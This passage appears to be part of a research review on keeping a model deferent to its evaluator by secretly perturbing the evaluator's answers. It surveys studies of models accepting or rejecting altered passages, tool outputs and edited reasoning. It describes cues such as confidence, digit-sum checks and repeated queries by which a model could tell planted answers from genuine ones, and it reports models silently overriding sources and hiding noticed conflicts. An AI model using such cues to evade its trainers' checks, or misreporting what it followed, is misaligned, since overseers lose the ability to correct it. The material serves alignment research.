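While the experiments above compare kinds of alteration, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the alteration. Its more than 1,200 questions cover drug dosages, news, dates, sports records, names and locations. Most numerical answers were multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10, and dates were moved by up to a century. For names and locations, a language model wrote slight, significant and comical variants, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, respectively.

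One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults. The source gives 30 mg.

| Version of the passage | Dose in the passage | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | – | 20 mg |
| One-tenth of the original | 3 mg | 20 mg |
| Two-fifths of the original | 12 mg | 20 mg |
| Original | 30 mg | 30 mg |
| One and a half times the original | 45 mg | 45 mg |
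| Ten times the original | 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model's unaided answer was 20 mg. The original passage contradicted this, and the model followed the passage. It also followed the version altered to 45 mg but rejected the other three alterations. On this question, trainers could have raised the dose by half without the model treating the passage differently from the original.

Across the dataset, models adopted altered values less often the further those values were from the truth. They differed in how much alteration they tolerated, and Claude Opus followed wrong passages about 30% less than GPT-4o did at the same degree of alteration.

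Wu and colleagues also recorded how models responded when their own answer was wrong and the passage was right. This makes *ClashEval* unusually useful for comparing altered answers with genuine disagreements. The last column shows differences calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Followed the passage when only the model's own answer was right | Followed the passage when only the passage was right | Difference |
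|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 58.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 48.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 29.5 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 52.9% | 79.3% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 21.5 points |

If failing to follow a passage counts as flagging it, the difference is *d* minus *f*. Claude Opus's behaviour alone implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.59 between these altered and genuine passages. That is a large gap for a model that nobody had trained to find alterations. The gap would presumably be smaller for a set without the most extreme values.

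Part of the gap comes from the difference in questions rather than the altered values. The first column covers questions the models could answer unaided, and the second covers questions they got wrong. The models were probably more confident on the first kind, and confidence makes a model more likely to keep its own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the words of its unaided answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the passage fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the domain.

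Confidence can also reveal perturbations, even if every altered answer is flawless. Suppose the trainee is sure about 900 of her 1,000 pots and always right about those, but would get 20 of the other 100 wrong. If the owner swaps 100 slips at random, about 90 will be for pots she is sure of and 10 for the rest. The chef's own surprises, about 18 of which remain after the swaps, all concern pots the trainee is unsure of. A slip that contradicts her when she is certain must therefore be a forgery. By following only those slips, she catches 90% of the forgeries, flags no genuine disagreements, and misses 28 bonuses in 1,000.

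This habit would be most harmful on new dishes, where she is unsure and most needs the chef. It might also be hard to instil through training, because the models in *ClashEval* do the opposite and rely on the passage more when they are unsure. But the example shows that choosing episodes at random doesn't make altered answers resemble genuine disagreements, because those cluster where the proxy is weak.

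Changing a fact about a real person can contradict what a model learned in training. Invented names avoid this because a model can't have learned anything about a person who doesn't exist, though it may detect that the name is unfamiliar. *MemoReason* (2026), a test of reasoning from documents, replaces 14 types of entity with fictitious ones while keeping the document's structure and the path to the answer fixed. Removing real names from a model's pretraining data would also prevent the contradiction.

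### Plausible contradictions and a recent model

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025, revised 2026) separated plausible contradictions from implausible ones and tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If a model's answer is that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradicting passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

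They also varied what they asked the model to do with the passage. In one task, models had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage matched its own knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted that knowledge implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

The conditional policy requires a similar skill, which GPT-5.2 often lacked when the passage was plausible. This suggests that the scheme has some natural protection, but only against a model working under instructions, since training could strengthen the skill. Some models already have more of it than others. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use their own knowledge, the share of answers that followed the false sentence fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

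Two features of the data complicate the comparison of plausible with implausible passages. Sun and colleagues drew the plausible ones from existing collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model may have been reasonable to change its answer. They produced the implausible ones by having GPT-4o rewrite passages. Some of the difference may therefore come from the style of the rewriting, which can itself reveal that a passage was altered.

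Plausibility mattered less when the task was to answer from the passage alone. All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their knowledge, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it knew. When models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference, and some models did slightly better with the implausible passages. Copying an altered answer is evidently much easier than drawing a conclusion from it. Models would therefore probably follow an evaluator's answer more readily when it settles a choice directly than when they have to interpret it.

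The same research shows a risk in how trainers assign rewards. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade free-text answers against a reference answer. One passage recommended home remedies for toothache, including motor oil. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, which implied "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the remedies were dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

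In the perturbation scheme, a grader like this could punish a model for following an altered answer, and so reward the proxy in the episodes meant to discourage it. Trainers can avoid this where a simple program can compare the model's action with the supplied answer.

### Silent correction

Models can also disregard an altered answer without revealing that they did. Similarly, a trainee cook might read "nine spoons" in a chef's note, decide that the chef meant one, use one, and report that she followed the note.

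In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, then asked models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. They counted a silent correction whenever the output contained the original entity and not the altered one.

They altered entities in two ways. In the first, they took an entity's numerical representation from BERT, an older Google language model, added random noise, and picked the nearest word in BERT's vocabulary. In the second, they told GPT-4o to choose a replacement of the same type, with similar length and capitalisation. The first method can replace a name of several words with a single word, so its results are likely to be cruder.

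The table gives the results for summaries. The raw rates look small because most summaries left out both versions of an entity. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, therefore give silent corrections as a share of cases where the summary mentioned at least one version.

| Model | All cases, noise method | All cases, GPT-4o method | Mentioned cases, noise method | Mentioned cases, GPT-4o method |
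|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 2.1% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 1.5% | 19% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 25% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 41% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% | 1.5% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 1.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 1.9% | 20% | 6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more silent corrections. The figures support this within the Llama family for the noise method, though the pattern is weak for replacements by GPT-4o. They also describe models trained to reason at length as more robust, but the evidence is mixed. Of these models, o1 corrected less than GPT-4o did with the noise method, while o4-mini corrected more than any other model in the table.

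An entity's position in a text probably affects correction less than the results from summaries suggest. With the noise method, GPT-4o silently corrected 11.8% of entities in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last quarter when summarizing, but summaries tend to leave out whatever comes late in a text. When GPT-4o rephrased the whole text instead, the rates were 18.0% and 13.7%.

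Question answering gave the models less room to leave things out. Asked an open question about the altered entity, both models again gave the altered version more often when the alteration was smoother. GPT-4o's answers exactly matched the altered version 74.0% of the time with the smoother replacements, which GPT-4o had chosen, and 58.1% of the time with the noise method. For o4-mini, the figures were 68.5% and 32.9%.

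A prompt telling models to use only the given text roughly halved silent corrections for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Much of the behaviour therefore depends on how a model interprets its task, and rewarding deference would probably suppress it further. Until then, trainers can't rely on a model to report that it has overruled an answer, so they have to compare what it does with the evaluator's answer.

### Disbelief, suspicion and reward

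A model can reject a false answer without recognising that a trainer planted it. If the trainee finds nine spoons on a slip, she may think the chef wrote the wrong number or is joking, and never suspect the owner. None of these experiments asked models who had altered a passage or why.

She can still learn the conditional policy without a correct theory, as long as forged slips seem wrong to her much more often than the chef's genuine surprises do. Experiments that include only falsehoods can't test whether this holds. *ClashEval* comes closest to testing it.

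Of the models in these experiments, only T5 in Longpre's training experiment was trained to follow altered answers. Under the perturbation scheme, a model that now rejects absurd answers would lose reward for doing so, and training would probably remove the habit quickly, as it did with T5. The model could still tell absurd answers from ordinary ones, and it might use that ability to decide which answers to follow. Models that often reject absurd answers now could therefore become good at detecting perturbed ones later.

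A model with a low rejection rate may still have noticed that something was wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could reliably answer unaided. For their own dataset, which covers psychology, economics and health at a professional level, they had a language model write documents supporting either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, without telling it which was right. They also used two older datasets, one of which, FaithEval, contains more blatant falsehoods.

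The models adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval. They mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their responses. The psychology documents misled them most and prompted the fewest warnings. These results are the best recent sign that capable models can miss careful alterations, although a model may have detected a conflict without mentioning it.

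Luo and colleagues found evidence of this. Gemini and the two open models noted conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanations they gave the user. Some responses, most visibly from Gemini and the Qwen models, pointed out the conflict but adopted the wrong answer anyway. Under the perturbation scheme, such a response would earn the full reward, whichever policy produced it.

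A model can show signs of recognizing a substitution without remarking on it. In about 70% of cases where T5 gave the substituted answer to a question from its training set, it was less confident than when it had answered from the original passage. *ClashEval* compared the probabilities of GPT-4o's answers with and without the passage, adjusted for differences in scale, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where either the passage or its unaided answer was right. Going back to its unaided answers at random, with the same rate of wrongly ignored passages, gave only 57.5%. GPT-4o's probabilities therefore contained information about which passages to trust that its own answers didn't use. Training that rewards telling accurate passages from altered ones could teach a model to use that information.

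All of these questions have factual answers, whereas an evaluator often gives judgements. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contradicting passages persuaded models less on facts that change over time or that people dispute than on stable facts. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than its popularity did. For stable facts about films and books, however, Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a fact's database entry did not. Judgements are closer to disputed facts, so models may resist altered judgements more than the high adoption rates on PopQA suggest. They would not necessarily recognise the alterations more easily, because a model can have firm views about how salty soup should be without having any record of what a particular chef wrote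 about it.

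## Calculators and search tools that return wrong answers

In the question-answering experiments, a model could check an altered passage only against its memory. When the source is a calculator, the model can also redo the calculation. Suppose the chef's slip reads "40 bowls, two grams of salt each, 90 grams in all". The trainee can see that the total is wrong without knowing anything about the chef's taste.

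### Checking a product

A working calculator gives 3,196 for 47 × 68. Four quick checks can expose a wrong answer:

- **Sign.** The product of two positive numbers is positive.
- **Size.** The answer should be near 50 × 70, which is 3,500.
- **Last digit.** 7 × 8 is 56, so the answer must end in 6.
- **Digit sum.** Add up a number's digits, and repeat until one digit remains. 47 gives 2 and 68 gives 5. Their product, 10, gives 1, so the answer must also give 1.

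| Calculator's answer | Change | Sign | Size | Last digit | Digit sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,196 | None | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 3,194 | Last digit | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 3,146 | Middle digit | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| −3,196 | Sign | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| 31,096 | Magnitude, through an extra 0 | passes | fails | passes | passes |

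These checks can also show a model that its own guess was wrong. If it guessed 3,296, the digit sum is 2, so the guess fails and the calculator's 3,196 passes. A model that checks its sources this way can flag nearly every altered product without flagging any genuine corrections. In the earlier notation, *d* is close to 1 and *f* is 0, the combination that undermines deference. Stored knowledge seldom distinguishes alterations from corrections this reliably, because a model that remembers a false fact may have no way to discover the mistake.

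A model that can do the multiplication itself can detect any altered product, however plausible the number. Trainers would have to use problems that the model can't check, and these become scarcer as models improve.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested whether models notice when a tool returns a wrong answer. Five models were given 300 equations, each with three whole numbers and two operations, along with the output of a calculator that was always wrong. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25. The models' accuracy was as much as 47% below their best results without a calculator. They tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it.

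In some trials, the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to check the tool's output. In a separate task, the models only had to accept or reject an output. Half of the outputs were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Correct answers, no warning | Correct answers, warning | Correct answers, warning and step-by-step reasoning | Correct accept-or-reject decisions, no warning |
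|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 89% | 92% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 42% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 84% | 83% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84% | 90% | 95% | 92% |

GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer only 23% of the time without a warning, but it judged 79% of outputs correctly when that was its only task. Since half the outputs were wrong, this means it rejected wrong outputs 58 percentage points more often than correct ones. The gap was 84 points for GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5. A model that copies a wrong answer may therefore be able to recognise that it is wrong.

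These gaps cover all correct outputs, but deference depends on the correct outputs that contradict the model's own answer. The closest evidence is that GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and Command-R+ detected most of the errors even in equations they couldn't solve, as the digit-sum example would suggest. The experiment doesn't show how often they wrongly rejected correct outputs on those equations.

Models rejected an output more often when it differed from the correct answer in more characters. The numerical size of the error mattered much less. Reversed signs were easiest to spot for GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5, changes of magnitude for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and changed last digits for Command-R+. All five models rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer was above a million.

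One version of the prompt instructed the model to check the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and then every digit, but this didn't reliably help more than the general warning. Worked examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 87% when it reasoned step by step without a warning. If a few examples can have that effect, training on thousands of episodes could probably make checking routine.

### Wrong values in the middle of a task

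Current models are much better at arithmetic, but they still miss many wrong tool outputs in longer tasks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on tasks drawn from online commerce. At each of 167 chosen points, every model received the same record of earlier steps. The value there was correct, plausible but wrong, or missing with an obvious failure. The model then completed the task freely.

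The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the tools returned correct values, 28% to 40% with plausible wrong values, and 51% to 56% with obvious failures. They noticed between 21% and 34% of the wrong values, with Claude Opus 4.8 noticing the most. These rates count only cases in which a model pointed out the anomaly and tried to do something about it, so they would miss a model that suspected an error but didn't mention it.

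Models noticed 34% of shifted numbers, but only 12% of wrong categories at the same level and 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a tool labels a viewer's main interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports". A model can find this error only by considering what the viewer watches, because "blockchain" is a plausible label on its own.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) found a similar contrast with an automatic detector instead of a model. The detector caught 25 of 30 faults that broke rules about structured values, such as numbers and fields, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text. It rarely flagged ordinary responses, raising an alarm on just 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, and some of those alarms may have been real faults.

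In the tasks designed by Zhang and colleagues, a model that repeated a query could receive the correct value. Models repeated the query in 147 runs with wrong values, and 87 of those runs recovered the correct one. None received the wrong value again. Trainers who perturb evaluator answers therefore need to store each altered answer and return it whenever the model repeats the query. Otherwise, the model can find the alterations by asking twice, in the same words or different ones, even if it has no idea what the answer should be.

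Models often fail to check tool results unless someone prompts them to. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool, the model confidently invented a result because it had accepted faulty data when it first saw it. Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to consider checking it before use. All three noticed more errors and repeated more queries, though Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before.

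Developers have good reasons to train this caution into models that use tools. *RE-Searcher* (2025) describes a search system that states its goal and then checks whether the results meet it, which makes it more resistant to misleading results. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites PALADIN, a system whose training raised its tool-failure recovery rate from 24% to 90%, though those failures were execution errors rather than plausible false values. A model with such training might already be good at finding altered answers before it encounters the perturbation scheme.

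Real tools also make mistakes, which makes altered answers somewhat harder to detect. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, documents failures that produce no error message. However, these mistakes make detection only slightly harder if genuine answers are wrong much less often than altered ones.

### Charging for each call

A model that doesn't consult its source never has an answer to inspect. Developers of search and calculator systems often want fewer calls, because each one takes time and money. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, trained models with a reward that falls as the number of calls rises. In one version, they multiply the reward for a correct answer by

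cos(*m*π / (2*m* + *c*))

where *m* is the number of calls and *c* controls how quickly the reward falls. If *c* is 2, for example, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.71 with one and 0.5 with two.

A penalty this large would make guessing more rewarding than consulting under the perturbation scheme in the earlier example. With a tenth of the answers perturbed, a model that always guesses loses 11.8% of its reward, while one that always consults once loses 29%. Trainers would have to perturb more than about 28% of the answers for consulting to earn more than guessing.

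In another version, the model makes several attempts at each question, and the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls sets the standard. Suppose seven attempts each make one search and answer correctly, and an eighth guesses correctly without searching. The guess earns the highest reward, even if it was lucky. *CARE-PO* (2026) criticises this standard because it changes with the model's behaviour. As the model guesses more, it becomes more likely that one attempt will be correct without any calls, which lowers the reward for attempts at that question that use the tool.

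Other researchers have refined the idea. *ToolSciVer* (2026) adds Wang and colleagues' efficiency term to a system that checks scientific claims. *AdaTIR* (2026) accounts for problem difficulty. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) trains a model according to what it can answer unaided.

| Study | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
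| Wang and colleagues | Down by up to 68.3% | Comparable |
| *ToolSciVer* | Down from 1.05 to 0.74 per example | Up 4.2 and 5.1 points on two tests |
| *AdaTIR*, on competition mathematics | Down 44.4% | Up 6.6 points |
| *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | Down 18% | Up 1.85 points on average |

Yan (2026), in *Act Wisely*, reports a still larger effect, with tool calls falling by orders of magnitude while accuracy rose. But reducing calls may sometimes lower accuracy. *AdaTIR* reports that Wang and colleagues' method consistently lost accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. That figure comes from *AdaTIR*'s comparison with its own competing method, and the comparison allowed the two systems different numbers of calls.

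Stable or rising accuracy is good for a search system, but it would hide the failure that matters for deference. The benchmarks score answers against a fixed reference, so a model can safely answer from a correct memory instead of searching. If an evaluator's answer changes, a model that has stopped checking it will miss the change.

*R1-Searcher++* (2025) rewards a model for retrieving less and includes a mechanism for memorising what the model retrieves. With an evaluator in place of the search tool, the same training would build a proxy for the evaluator from its past answers and explicitly reward the model for using that proxy.

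Penalising only unnecessary calls wouldn't remove the danger. *SAAS* (2026) penalises every search on questions that don't need one, and only the surplus searches on questions that do. The penalty applies only when the final answer is fully correct. A model trained this way would learn to consult an evaluator on unfamiliar topics and stop consulting it on familiar ones, but the evaluator must also be able to correct the model when it is confident.

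Without an explicit penalty for tool calls, training can raise or lower their number. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a system for reasoning about images, calls fell from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on an arithmetic puzzle raised calls from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy improved. A model can therefore keep using a tool that continues to earn reward, and the perturbation scheme relies on this. But *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether before it learns when they help.

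Much of this research treats reliance on a tool as a defect, which Wang and colleagues call cognitive offloading. Maty, in a student project at Stanford, describes small models whose ability collapses when they lose access to their calculator, and proposes withdrawing it gradually during training. Designers who want a model to defer to an evaluator, however, want this reliance, so they should be wary of applying a general penalty for tool calls to evaluator calls.

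### A language model in place of the search engine

The perturbation scheme needs a supply of artificial answers that a model will treat like real ones. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, built a working pipeline of this kind for a different purpose. Training a search system can require many thousands of queries, which are expensive on a commercial search engine, and the quality of the results is hard to control. They replaced the search engine with a language model:

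1. They let a language model use a real search engine and collected its queries and the documents it received. Another judgement by a language model sorted the documents into useful ones, which contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy ones, which didn't.
2. They fine-tuned a simulator on these examples. A word in its prompt determines whether it writes useful or noisy documents, and the prompt also includes the question and the correct answer.
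3. They trained a second model, the searcher, to answer questions. Whenever it searched, the simulator wrote five short documents.
4. They increased the share of noisy results as training progressed, and rewarded the searcher for the overlap between its answer and the correct one.
5. They tested the searcher with live Google results.

The probability of noisy results at step *i* of *m* is

*p* = *p*ₛ + (4^(*i*/*m*) − 1) / 3 × (*p*ₑ − *p*ₛ)

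where *p*ₛ and *p*ₑ are the starting and final probabilities. For a searcher with 7 billion parameters, these were 0 and 0.75. At the halfway point, 4^(1/2) is 2, so the formula gives 0.25. Most of the increase therefore comes late, after the searcher has learned how to search. In a test on a smaller searcher, this schedule gave an average accuracy of 34.5%, compared with 32.6% when the probability stayed at 0.5 throughout.

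Training on simulated results carried over well to Google. The table gives the smaller searcher's average accuracy across seven sets of questions.

| Source of results during training | Accuracy with Google |
|---|---|
| Simulator with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 34.5% |
| Simulator with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 33.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |
| Simulator with 14 billion parameters, prompted only | 31.5% |
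| Simulator with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 30.5% |

Simulators without fine-tuning wrote in a noticeably different style from real search results, and Sun, Qiao and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to this difference. Fine-tuning the largest simulator raised accuracy by 3 points. This suggests that closer imitation helps, but accuracy on questions doesn't measure how closely the simulated documents match real search results.

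Sun, Qiao and colleagues report no test of whether the trained searcher could tell simulated results from real ones. Its success with Google doesn't show whether it could, because it had no reason to treat the two differently. All its training search results came from the simulator, and the reward always depended on the correct answer. In the perturbation scheme, altered and genuine answers both appear during training, and a model with a good proxy can save effort by telling them apart.

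The published examples suggest that a knowledgeable model might be able to detect simulated search results. One of the simulator's documents about the 2018 Tour de France, which was meant to be useful, correctly places Tom Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, the winner, third. Real search engines also return errors, so one such document is weak evidence of simulation, but frequent errors of this kind would be stronger evidence.

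The noisy documents also differ from perturbed answers in that they generally omit the answer instead of asserting a false one. For the same question about the Tour, they discuss prize money and time gaps. The searcher can search again, and it gets no reward for believing a bad document. *ZeroSearch* shows that trainers can supply artificial source answers at scale and control their quality, but its reward trains the searcher to disregard poor results. A perturbation scheme would need a similar supply of answers and a different reward.

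### Judgements with nothing to recompute

How much of this applies to an evaluator depends on what it judges. If the evaluator is a program that runs tests on code, a capable model can often run or simulate the same tests. An altered verdict would then be as easy to detect as a calculator's wrong answer to a multiplication problem. Trainers would gain little from perturbing such verdicts, but they would also have less need for the model to defer to the evaluator when anyone can check the answer.

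A model usually can't check a person's judgement about which of two plans is better the way it can check a calculation with a digit sum. It can reason at length about what the person would prefer, but this only produces a more careful proxy. If the proxy differs from the answer, either the trainers altered the answer or the proxy is wrong, and the comparison alone can't show which. Flagging every such difference does no harm, as the earlier calculation showed. The wrong categories that Zhang and colleagues' models mostly missed are closer to this case than a calculator's digits are, although the model can still look up the correct category.

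A model can still partly check an evaluator's answers. An answer may include a reason that supports the opposite choice, or a total that doesn't match its parts. An evaluator who prefers plan A to plan B, and B to C, would usually prefer A to C, so altering one of these answers can create a contradiction that the model could detect without knowing which plan is best. People also contradict themselves, so a contradiction is weaker evidence of alteration than a failed digit sum. Trainers could weaken this evidence further by altering related answers together, but this would also change more of what the model learns about the evaluator.

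The pressure to skip consultation doesn't depend on whether the model can check the answer. The pressure may even be stronger for human judgements, because people are slower and more expensive than calculators. If an outcome has no independent measure, only comparing the model's guesses with the evaluator's own answers can reveal that the model has stopped asking and is guessing wrongly.

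## Edits to a model's own words

The experiments with passages and tools mostly measured whether models went along with false information. Other researchers have altered a model's own writing, rather than an evaluator's answer, and then either asked the model whether someone had tampered with the text or waited to see if it mentioned the change.

A model can check for edits to its own words by comparing the text with what it would have written. Applied to an evaluator's answers, the same comparison would flag both altered answers and genuine disagreements, so it wouldn't help the model tell them apart. But a model that detects edits through odd wording, broken logic or clumsy insertions could use the same signs to separate the two.

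### Changes to written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on everything written so far, so an experimenter can stop the model, edit its reasoning and let it continue from the edited version. Text that someone else puts in place of the model's own output is called a prefill.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B. The models worked on graduate-level science questions, general academic questions and competition mathematics. The researchers told the models that someone might have altered their chains of thought. They altered half of them, so guessing would score 50%.

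In some trials, the models judged a finished chain of thought. Their accuracy was modestly above 50%, but the difference was often small enough to be due to chance. Even when the researchers had deleted the second half, most results on the science and general questions were no better than guessing. Replacing the whole chain with another model's reasoning on the same problem was about as hard to detect. The models tended to do best when the researchers had inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest.

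In other trials, the researchers altered the first half of a chain of reasoning, and the model had to finish it and point out any changes as it went. Accuracy was mostly similar or worse, and sometimes fell below 50%. Without a warning that someone might have edited the text, the models didn't comment on the changes.

Napa and colleagues extended an informal November 2025 investigation that tested DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. In one test, the experimenters replaced a sentence of the models' reasoning with "I'm a pirate!" R1 reported a modification 42.2% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B only 1.4%, although the experimenters had trouble getting GPT-OSS-120B to understand that anyone could edit its reasoning. When another model paraphrased the sentence instead, both models identified the paraphrase at about the rate expected by chance.

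The experimenters also made the models pick the sentence most likely to have been planted, whether or not they thought there was one. R1 picked the pirate sentence in 56.8% of cases. So in at least 14.6% of cases, it picked the planted sentence but didn't report any tampering.

Napa and colleagues ran a similar test in which they told the models that there was a change and asked where it was. GPT-OSS-120B located the rainforest sentence 42.5% of the time on the general academic questions, and Qwen3 did so 89.5% of the time. Every model's success rate at locating a deleted or paraphrased step was in the low single digits. The models' accuracy at detecting a change during reasoning fell below chance when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step.

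This helps trainers, since an altered answer would normally be relevant to the query. The few subtler edits that models did detect show what trainers should avoid. Kimi K2.5 located one deleted step because the reasoning went through the options in order and skipped H. It located a paraphrased step because the discussion of every other option used the same stock phrase. Both clues come from comparing one part of a text with another, so a long answer with reasons gives a model more to compare than a bare verdict does.

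Models also did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own. On the general academic questions, the difference was not statistically significant for any of the four models. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models can spot abnormal reasoning in general and have no special familiarity with their own. If they are right, the results apply to an evaluator's answers more than one would expect from tests on models' own words. But that test had only 200 questions, so it could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

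A model that misses an edit may adopt it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a problem along with a chain of thought introduced as the model's "previous thought". They had taken the text from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in its results. In one example, R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, but when it saw the altered reasoning, it adopted a product with one wrong digit, an error that a digit-sum check would have exposed.

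On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 means complete resistance to the false digit and 1 means complete adoption. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.50. Telling R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong and to start again lowered its score only to 0.83. Six problems are too few to rank the models, but the results fit those from the broken calculator, where models also copied answers they could have checked.

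### A word replaced during writing

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) edited models' answers instead of their reasoning, without warning the models. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word or phrase, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the edited text. Each of the 19 open models went through 10,100 trials, which paired 100 questions with 101 replacements: 100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share.

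Three of the 19 models also served as judges and classified every model's replies by majority vote. The share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% for Phi-4 and one of the Gemma 4 models to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B and a small DeepSeek model. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word.

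Models that did comment usually gave a false explanation. Some cited a typo in the user's question. Gemma 3 27B, after "scarf" had appeared throughout its answer, wrote that it had been trying to be playful. The phrase "Mandela effect", a possible hint, raised the share of replies with a comment only from 16% to 22%, while the share that went wrong rose from 78% to 89%.

Cetoli also measured how each model's predictions changed. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is

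*s* = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm.

For each replacement, Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after it and compared this with the average for the model's unaltered answer to the same question. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, which means that the typical probability of a token, measured by the geometric mean, fell by about 6% to 42%.

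| Model | Rise in surprisal | Replies that remarked on an odd word |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 nats | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 nats | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 nats | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 nats | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 nats | 1% |

The models whose predictions changed most were not the ones that commented most often on the alterations. A low rate of comments is therefore poor evidence that an alteration did not affect a model's processing.

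But higher surprisal doesn't show that the model suspected an edit. Almost any misplaced word makes the text after it harder to predict. The altered answers also soon diverged from the unaltered ones, so the two surprisal averages come from different texts. An evaluator's genuinely surprising answers might raise a model's surprisal as much as synthetic ones do, and Cetoli's experiment includes no genuine disagreements for comparison. The edits were also far cruder than any a careful trainer would make.

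### Intended words and inserted ones

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) examined how a model might recognise words that it didn't choose. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically replied that it was an accident.

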